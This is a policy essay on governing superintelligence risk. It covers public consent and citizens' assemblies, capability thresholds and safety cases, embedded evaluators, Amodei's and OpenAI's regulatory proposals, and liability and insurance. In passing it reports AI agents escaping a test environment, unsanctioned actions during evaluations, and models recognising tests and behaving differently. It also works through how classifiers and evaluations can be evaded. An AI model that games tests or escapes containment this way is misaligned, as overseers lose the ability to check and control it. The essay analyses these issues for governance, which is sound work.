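The British limits allow workers to face ten times as much risk as the general public. One justification is that workers choose the job and are paid for it, while someone who lives near the plant may gain nothing and cannot easily move. If a company builds superintelligence, nearly everyone is in the neighbour's position, except that they cannot move away at all.

Consent cannot require everyone to agree, because a single refusal would block any technology. Häggström's standard of a solid majority of the world's population avoids this, though it lets the majority risk the minority's lives. Elected governments usually consent to risks on behalf of their citizens. But the US government, which has the most power over the leading companies, represents about 4% of the people who would share the risk.

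Britain tried to involve the public in its limits on nuclear risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. On his recommendation, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its reasoning so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. When HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, its consultation received just over 150 responses, according to its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Most were favourable, but so few responses can hardly represent national opinion.

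The Future of Life Institute, which published the Superintelligence Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. This shows widespread unease, but "proven safe" doesn't specify how much risk people would accept, and they may answer differently after hearing the arguments that AI could cure diseases or that rivals could build it first.

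### Landemore's global consultation

Citizens' assemblies try to solve that problem by giving ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, time to hear evidence and argue before they decide. In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed building up to a global assembly in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. Second, people would debate the draft online, with AI systems moderating. Third, national assemblies and, where possible, referendums would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could approve, change or replace the text.

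She starts with chatbots because assemblies are slow and the companies can already reach many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, and in 2022 Meta ran small-group discussions online with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. These trials show that companies can consult many people quickly, but neither tested whether people can agree on an acceptable risk of extinction. Anthropic asked how people use AI and what they hope for from it, and Meta asked about harassment in virtual reality.

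Landemore concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity. She also concedes that many models' outputs reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the countries surveyed, so their summaries could flatten real disagreement, and that it may be unclear how a model condensed millions of answers into one text. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them, and that the slower stages could do the same for AI. Her analogy is weakest for irreversible decisions, because no later generation could correct a constitution after human extinction.

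The companies would also run the first consultation on how to restrict their own business. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. Unless someone independent controls the questions and summaries, a company could use the consultation to claim consent that nobody had given.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments both cite and violate. She hopes states that refuse to take part would lose access to joint research and chips, but the countries that control the chips would have to agree. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include only about 42 Americans, and it is hard to imagine a US government accepting its verdict on American companies.

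An assembly also needs a suitable question. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but argues that believing in public deliberation does not settle which AI decisions they should make. Ordinary people are as qualified as anyone to decide how much risk the cures are worth, or whether future generations count, but they are not well placed to judge whether a particular model can escape its test environment. An assembly could set the limit on risk and leave specialists to estimate the risk, though the specialists' disagreements would then largely determine what the limit allowed.

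Someone must also hold companies to the decision after the assembly ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary assemblies and more to lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

### Overseeing what nobody understands

A more basic objection is that people cannot legitimately oversee a system that nobody understands. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, notice abuses of power and do something about them. Rost applies six tests of legitimate authority to an imagined superintelligence with limited governing powers, and it fails four. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of these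 failures. The other two are that citizens could not follow its reasoning and could not effectively contest the decisions of something permanently more capable than they are. The usual safeguards would also weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to see what the system is doing.

People accept authority they don't understand. Patients who cannot check a surgeon's reasoning can still find out how earlier patients fared. Rost considers the philosopher Joseph Raz's similar theory of authority but objects that people must still be able to judge the results for themselves. A superintelligence would have no track record at first and might be able to make its results look better than they were.

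Rost's argument concerns an AI that governs, so it applies less directly to the decision whether to build one. People can understand that decision in outline, including who would gain, who would share the danger and how little anyone knows about the size of that danger. The difficulty comes after they agree, because they could withdraw their consent only if they could still see what the superintelligence was doing and switch it off. A parliament, by contrast, can rewrite its central bank's mandate if it dislikes what the bank is doing.

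## Can capability thresholds, safety evidence and outside inspection contain the risk?

A limit on acceptable risk has no effect unless someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Frontier developers and the people who want to regulate them mostly propose the same procedure. The developer or a regulator sets a capability threshold, and testers check whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An outsider checks the work, and training or release then goes ahead or stops.

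### One model from threshold to release

Suppose a company is building a model that might be able to break into well-defended computer networks, and it sets the threshold at doing so without human help. That threshold covers only a danger somebody thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities to emerge in coming models, but he concedes that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If nobody listed the dangerous ability, the model passes and the alarm is missed. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms. If the company counts any working attack, including those hackers can already download, it will pay for safeguards that protect nobody.

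The first thresholds were also vague. Companies set them in "if-then commitments", which are promises to add certain safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the early commitments to a rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and revises as it finds problems. He thinks this approach may be the best hope, because thorough research on the risks could take decades. But it works only if people survive the early versions' failures.

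Developers often learn what a new model can do only after building it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. They also need many test runs to catch behaviour that occurs only occasionally. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute logged unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, Freedom Bunker reports. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing none. Behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear in 122 runs, yet it would occur often in a model with millions of users.

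Repeating a test doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests and current methods of auditing their alignment to become less effective. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A practice network may have no defenders watching it, so a model that breaks into one might fail to break into a real company's network.

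Once the model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful requests. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts to misuse the model. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier also blocks 1% of honest requests, it will refuse about 10,000 of every million, from people such as security engineers who want to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit.

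A safety case combines the test results and the safeguards into one argument. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. Such a case can rest on a mistaken assumption, like OpenAI's belief in July that its test environment was sealed. It also covers only the stated use, so a good argument for letting a model answer customers' questions does little to justify letting it work unattended on its successor. A regulator could also reject a safe model because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing case for it.

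Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for aggressively searching safety cases for flaws before a model is first used. The blogger thezvi worries about developers who don't want to find flaws. He supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to write requirements for them that a determined company would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

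### One test before 200 releases

Even a good test makes mistakes when developers use it often. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year for ten years, and four of these 200 models are dangerous. Suppose also that the test catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

The chance that all four dangerous models fail the test is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%, so there is a 19% chance that at least one passes and is released. The test also fails about 20 of the 196 safe models. Of the roughly 23 models that fail, only about four are dangerous, so a manager who assumes any given failed model is safe will usually be right.

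| Procedure | Chance that at least one dangerous model gets out | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 19% | About 20 |
| Two independent tests, and a model must pass both | 1% | About 37 |
| Two tests, but the second misses half of what the first misses | 10% | About 37 |
| One test, and managers override one alarm in four | 74% | About 15 |
| One test, and dangerous models see through it half of the time | About 95% | About 20 |

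A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's, though it nearly doubles false alarms. Overriding alarms does far more harm than the test's own errors. The last row assumes that the test catches 95% of the dangerous models that fail to recognise it and none of those that do recognise it. More capable models will probably recognise tests more often, so the test is likely to become less reliable as the danger grows.

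### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to make alarms harder to override or ignore. Amodei wrote in his September essay that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced this after complaints that companies could control outside reviews by restricting access and publication.

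Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR, an NGO, employee-level access. METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are designed. It can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

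Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. A bank examiner, unlike METR, works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

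In a report on Anthropic published on 5 November, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report came from a separate project that began before METR's staff moved in. By Freedom Bunker's account, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. The report still disclosed something important that Anthropic's rivals have not revealed about themselves, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

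Evaluators can also be too lenient. If each of five evaluators independently has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a company that has all five test such a model and publishes the most favourable verdict will get a clearance 23% of the time. In June Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators may also raise false alarms, because they will be blamed more for missing a disaster than for causing an unnecessary delay. False alarms do limited harm while evaluators can only publish their findings, but they would do more if a bad report could stop a release.

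### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed making most of this procedure compulsory in the United States. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier.

- Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
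- Testing and auditing. A government agency, or an outside organisation that the government licenses, would test models. If the risk to society was unacceptable, officials could block release, internal use or training under a clear procedure.
- Embedded evaluators. Companies would have to let them in.
- A limit on recursive self-improvement. A much more capable new model could not help improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
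- Pacing. Officials could stop the training or deployment of models that reach a given level of ability without safety and security to match.

Together these principles cover all four of a developer's decisions about a model, including whether to let it help build its successor. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from speeding up out of control. However fast AI research becomes, a 90-day wait means that models can help build their successors only about four times a year, and a 60-day wait about six times, whereas a 14-day wait would allow about 26.

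The wait limits how often models can improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the wait would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might therefore argue that each of several small improvements was too minor to count. The previous model could also continue the research during the wait. If the new model proved safe, the company would have lost two or three months of its help, a long time in such a close race. A law requiring every American developer to wait would roughly preserve the gaps between them, but it would not slow Chinese developers.

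thezvi complains that nothing forces companies to act on test results. Giving officials the power to block a model would address this, but they could misuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. Officials, like evaluators, may also prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are still not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone even if the others were careful.

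Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It is delaying pretraining by six weeks while smaller research projects continue, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its 14-day hold on new models is a shorter version of the proposed waiting period. Anthropic will judge for itself whether the improvements are good enough, so it could end the delay too soon if it misjudges them.

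Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed in late October that the company had delayed training for more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. This is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic simply missed its schedule, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Still, the delay is small given the speed METR measured. A company that stops for six weeks and then works at twice its old pace for six weeks gets as far as it would have by working at the old pace for all twelve.

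### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

In OpenAI's proposal of the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, raise a different worry. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

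The proposed measure of intelligence is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability a model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, its average error over N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.77, and its perplexity is e<sup>0.77</sup>, or about 2.2. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

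In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He reports that models below 0.8 have shown "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt. He thinks AI could start producing pretraining advances faster than monitoring can keep up as early as 2027.

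One clear advantage of perplexity over most capability tests is that a developer can track it during training, and so could stop at an agreed score before anyone had used the finished system. But it misses much of what makes a model capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in that time, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would hardly have held the company back.

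The scores are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence, so the same drop in perplexity would not always add the same amount of danger.

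The proposal doesn't set a number for the first limit either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's example of a milestone for going further is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that his proposal leaves open how anyone would measure it. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested limiting the yearly growth of frontier capability and called for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

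A more basic objection is that what a model is permitted to do matters more than how intelligent it is. A brilliant model that can only answer questions in a sealed laboratory may be less dangerous than a weaker one with internet access, a bank account and permission to change its successor's training. On this view, regulators should limit those permissions, which are easier to list and inspect than intelligence. Altman and Brockman could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get round any limit on its actions, or persuade people to lift it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were far from superintelligent, yet they broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Limits on actions are therefore more useful for models that people can still contain, while a limit on intelligence would matter most for models that they could not.

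### What companies did when a model looked dangerous

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is defensible, because pausing alone may achieve little if a rival carries on. But it removes the promise in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In November Anthropic delayed its next model even without the pledge, but that delay was voluntary and Anthropic could choose to end it.

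OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, tie safeguards to levels of ability in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The threshold triggered safeguards rather than a ban, as capability thresholds are supposed to do. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

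OpenAI paused later that month after an incident revealed a weakness that the earlier procedure had missed. The pause was a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company will stop after a warning that does limited damage, but it is weaker evidence that a company would stop before such a warning.

OpenAI's decision to withhold a model is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a release. In late September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame, the company gave up plans to release Astra's successor because it had done worse in safety tests. Those results outweighed strong commercial reasons to release it. Because the model never reached the public, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were right about the risk.

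In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release because it judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software. Freedom Bunker claims that an outside group gained access to it on the first day. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Better safeguards or lower standards might explain that decision, but outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

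These decisions haven't slowed the general pace of releases much. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November Anthropic released its strongest models so far, restricting one of them to organisations it had vetted. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Restraint doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though the same essay contained other news that could have moved the price.

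The companies have held back valuable models and stopped training at some cost, so their record is better than their harshest critics suggest. But each company set its own rule, judged whether a model met it and could change it afterwards. Outsiders know only about the cases that companies disclosed or journalists discovered.

### Which rules apply before release

The binding laws mostly require companies to publish their practices and report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state laws and foreign rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice had become law.

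The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. According to Business Standard's summary, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties cover risks that arise during development as well as use, so a company must meet some of them before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that kept a model for its own research would largely escape it.

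California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state some information about models that no customer has seen, but it can't order a company to stop using one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, would add regular reports on a company's overall risk and reviews by independent evaluators.

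The White House Accord of September addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. Its signatories promised outside auditors and standards for internal controls, but neither is due yet, so nobody can judge how demanding they will be. The accord could cover training and internal use sooner than a new law would, because its controls apply inside the companies. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the company would face embarrassment.

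| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Before training or internal use | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Covers risks from development, mainly for models bound for the European market | Can restrict or withdraw a model on that market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | None; fines for violations |
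| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework | None; fines for violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, with standards still to come | None |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal only | Risk assessments and tests | Could block training, internal use or release |

Congress has passed nothing since October that would fill the last column for American companies, and filling it would take more than a grant of power. In June, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that an earlier OpenAI proposal for federal rules was far more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, define thresholds or set up bodies to assess them. Policymakers would have to build most of what the system needs to work.

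For now, the US government can delay a release through its unpublished review of new models, but it leaves training and internal use almost entirely to the companies. Freedom Bunker, citing people familiar with internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each have an unreleased model far more capable than anything they have put on sale. If that is true, the law covers the country's strongest models least.

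## Can liability, insurance and resilience limit a catastrophe?

Where officials cannot stop a model in advance, the law can still make its developer pay for the damage. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, which gives a company a reason to treat harm to others as its own loss. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage and the developer must pay for all of it, the developer's expected liability is $100 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. This leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, which usually knows the most about its own model.

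Under American law, victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is hard to prove when nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. The law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to hold a model back when no available precaution would make it safe.

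### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected loss is $1 trillion. But the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

| Safety measure | Expected harm it prevents | Expected saving to the firm |
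|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk entirely | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Halve the chance of the disaster | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| Limit the damage to $10 trillion | $900 billion | Nothing |

If each measure cost $20 billion, all three would be worth far more to society than they cost, but a firm that considered only its own finances would reject them all. Limiting the damage from $100 trillion to $10 trillion saves the firm nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

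If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, so the firm can expect to pay no damages. Its managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without legal liability, but that reason extends only to the lives they care about. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) thinks AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and gives this as one reason for regulation.

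### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes collecting some of the money before such a disaster, by having courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation in smaller cases that could have become one. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a test and did $10 million of damage before someone happened to notice, the developer would pay the $10 million plus a charge for the catastrophe it had risked.

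Let p be the chance that the developer's conduct ends in the uninsurable disaster, L the loss from that disaster, and q the chance that the conduct instead leads to a smaller case that reaches a court. A charge of D in the smaller case adds q × D to the developer's expected bill. For this to equal the expected loss from the disaster, the charge has to be

D = p × L / q

Suppose a disaster would cause $100 trillion in losses and the smaller case has a 20% chance of happening. If the chance of the disaster is 0.1%, the charge is $500 billion, which a firm worth $1 trillion could pay. If the chance is 1%, the charge is $5 trillion, which the firm could not pay. With a loss this large, the firm can afford the charge only if the smaller case is at least 100 times as likely as the disaster. The remedy therefore suits dangers that produce many small accidents first, and it fails for a loss of control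 that comes with little warning.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster much less likely, for instance by stopping its agents from attacking outsiders who might sue but leaving the agents' aims unchanged. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this problem and proposes to weight the damages by an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of disaster falls when the risk of the smaller harm falls by 1%. A break-in should then lead to heavy damages if preventing break-ins would also make a loss of control much less likely, and to light damages if it would have little effect on that risk.

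A court would have to estimate p, q and this elasticity, and experts disagree about p. With the other numbers unchanged, an expert witness who used the 20% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group would ask for about 170 times as much as one who used the sceptics' 0.12%. Supporters can reply that a rough charge is better than none. In the example, ordinary liability makes the firm bear 1% of the expected harm, so even a charge set at a tenth of the right amount would make it bear about ten times as much. But a charge set far too high could bankrupt a company over a minor fault.

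American courts would probably not award $500 billion in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 50,000 times the compensation.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disputes three other scholars' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. His case is good for harms that a developer can pay for, since liability charges the developer directly for the risk. For a loss a hundred times the firm's value, his remedy needs a change in the law and a forecast that nobody can make, so the other scholars' view seems closer to the truth.

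### What the nuclear industry pays

Compulsory insurance can make more money available to victims than the firm's own assets would cover, and the premiums make the firm pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Weil would require developers to carry more cover as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The United States has run a compulsory scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

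The owner of each large US nuclear site buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident at any site costs more than that, the owners of all US reactors contribute. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion. Owners make these contributions only after an accident. By the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, or about $2.3 billion for all 95 reactors, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years. Congress would have to approve any compensation beyond the full amount, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. No accident has yet cost more than the private insurance covers, so the system of shared contributions remains untested.

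Pooling gives every owner a financial reason to want the others to run their plants carefully. That would be valuable in AI, where one company's mistake could hurt all of them. But the pool would still be small compared with the largest losses. If ten developers each had to contribute $50 billion, it would hold $500 billion, or 0.5% of a $100 trillion loss.

Price-Anderson also caps the industry's liability, and the NRC says this cap helped encourage private investment. A similar cap would give an AI developer less reason to be careful. If liability were capped at $16 billion, the expected bill for the trillion-dollar firm in the example would fall from $10 billion to $160 million, and the public would bear more of the risk.

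### What insurers can price

Insurers can price AI errors most easily when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and a $200 million reserve will cover them in almost every year. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion about once a century. The same reserve would cover 2% of that.

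Insurers lack a long record of AI losses, so they often test a model in simulations to measure its error rate. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, these tests amount to an audit of the technology, and even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to lose money if its assessment is wrong. Testing works best for frequent, recognisable errors. An insurer can check whether a customer-service agent gives wrong refunds, but it has no better way than anyone else to measure the chance that a much stronger model escapes human control.

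Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (December 2025) reported that insurers were excluding AI from more of their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The definition quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that is trained on data and can produce text, images, audio, video or code. These exclusions are optional, but Jones Day expects them to spread, and its *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) adds that the insurer Berkley has written a broader one that it calls "absolute".

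By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only allows an insurer to use the wording. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* noted that nobody would know how widely insurers applied the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

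Some insurers sell AI cover, but not on the scale developers need. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told the Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic conceded in its October share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short on an ordinary claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

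A law that required full insurance for a $100 trillion loss would act as a ban, because no developer could comply. A requirement of a few hundred million dollars might lead to useful inspections but would leave the worst risks uninsured. Some people in the industry want the government to cover losses above a certain level. Unless the government charged more for riskier models, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

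### AI as a normal technology

Liability and insurance mostly determine who pays for damage, while resilience measures are meant to reduce the damage and speed recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject basing policy on probabilities of extinction, made the fullest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. It argues that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, and that people and organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea, and focuses more on how much power people give a system than on how intelligent it is. It classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that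 further research might show the true risk is zero.

They therefore think superintelligence is a poor target for policy. Rules designed to contain it would put AI in the hands of a few companies, which would add to the dangers of monopoly and abuse of power if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Having so few companies would also create single points of failure, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used the same Windows software.

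*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September 2026, revises some earlier views in response to that year's incidents. It concedes that earlier work on this view paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking. The paper now calls for laws that make companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and for more investment in controlling agents. But it treats the incidents as support for the view that dangers emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public when the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

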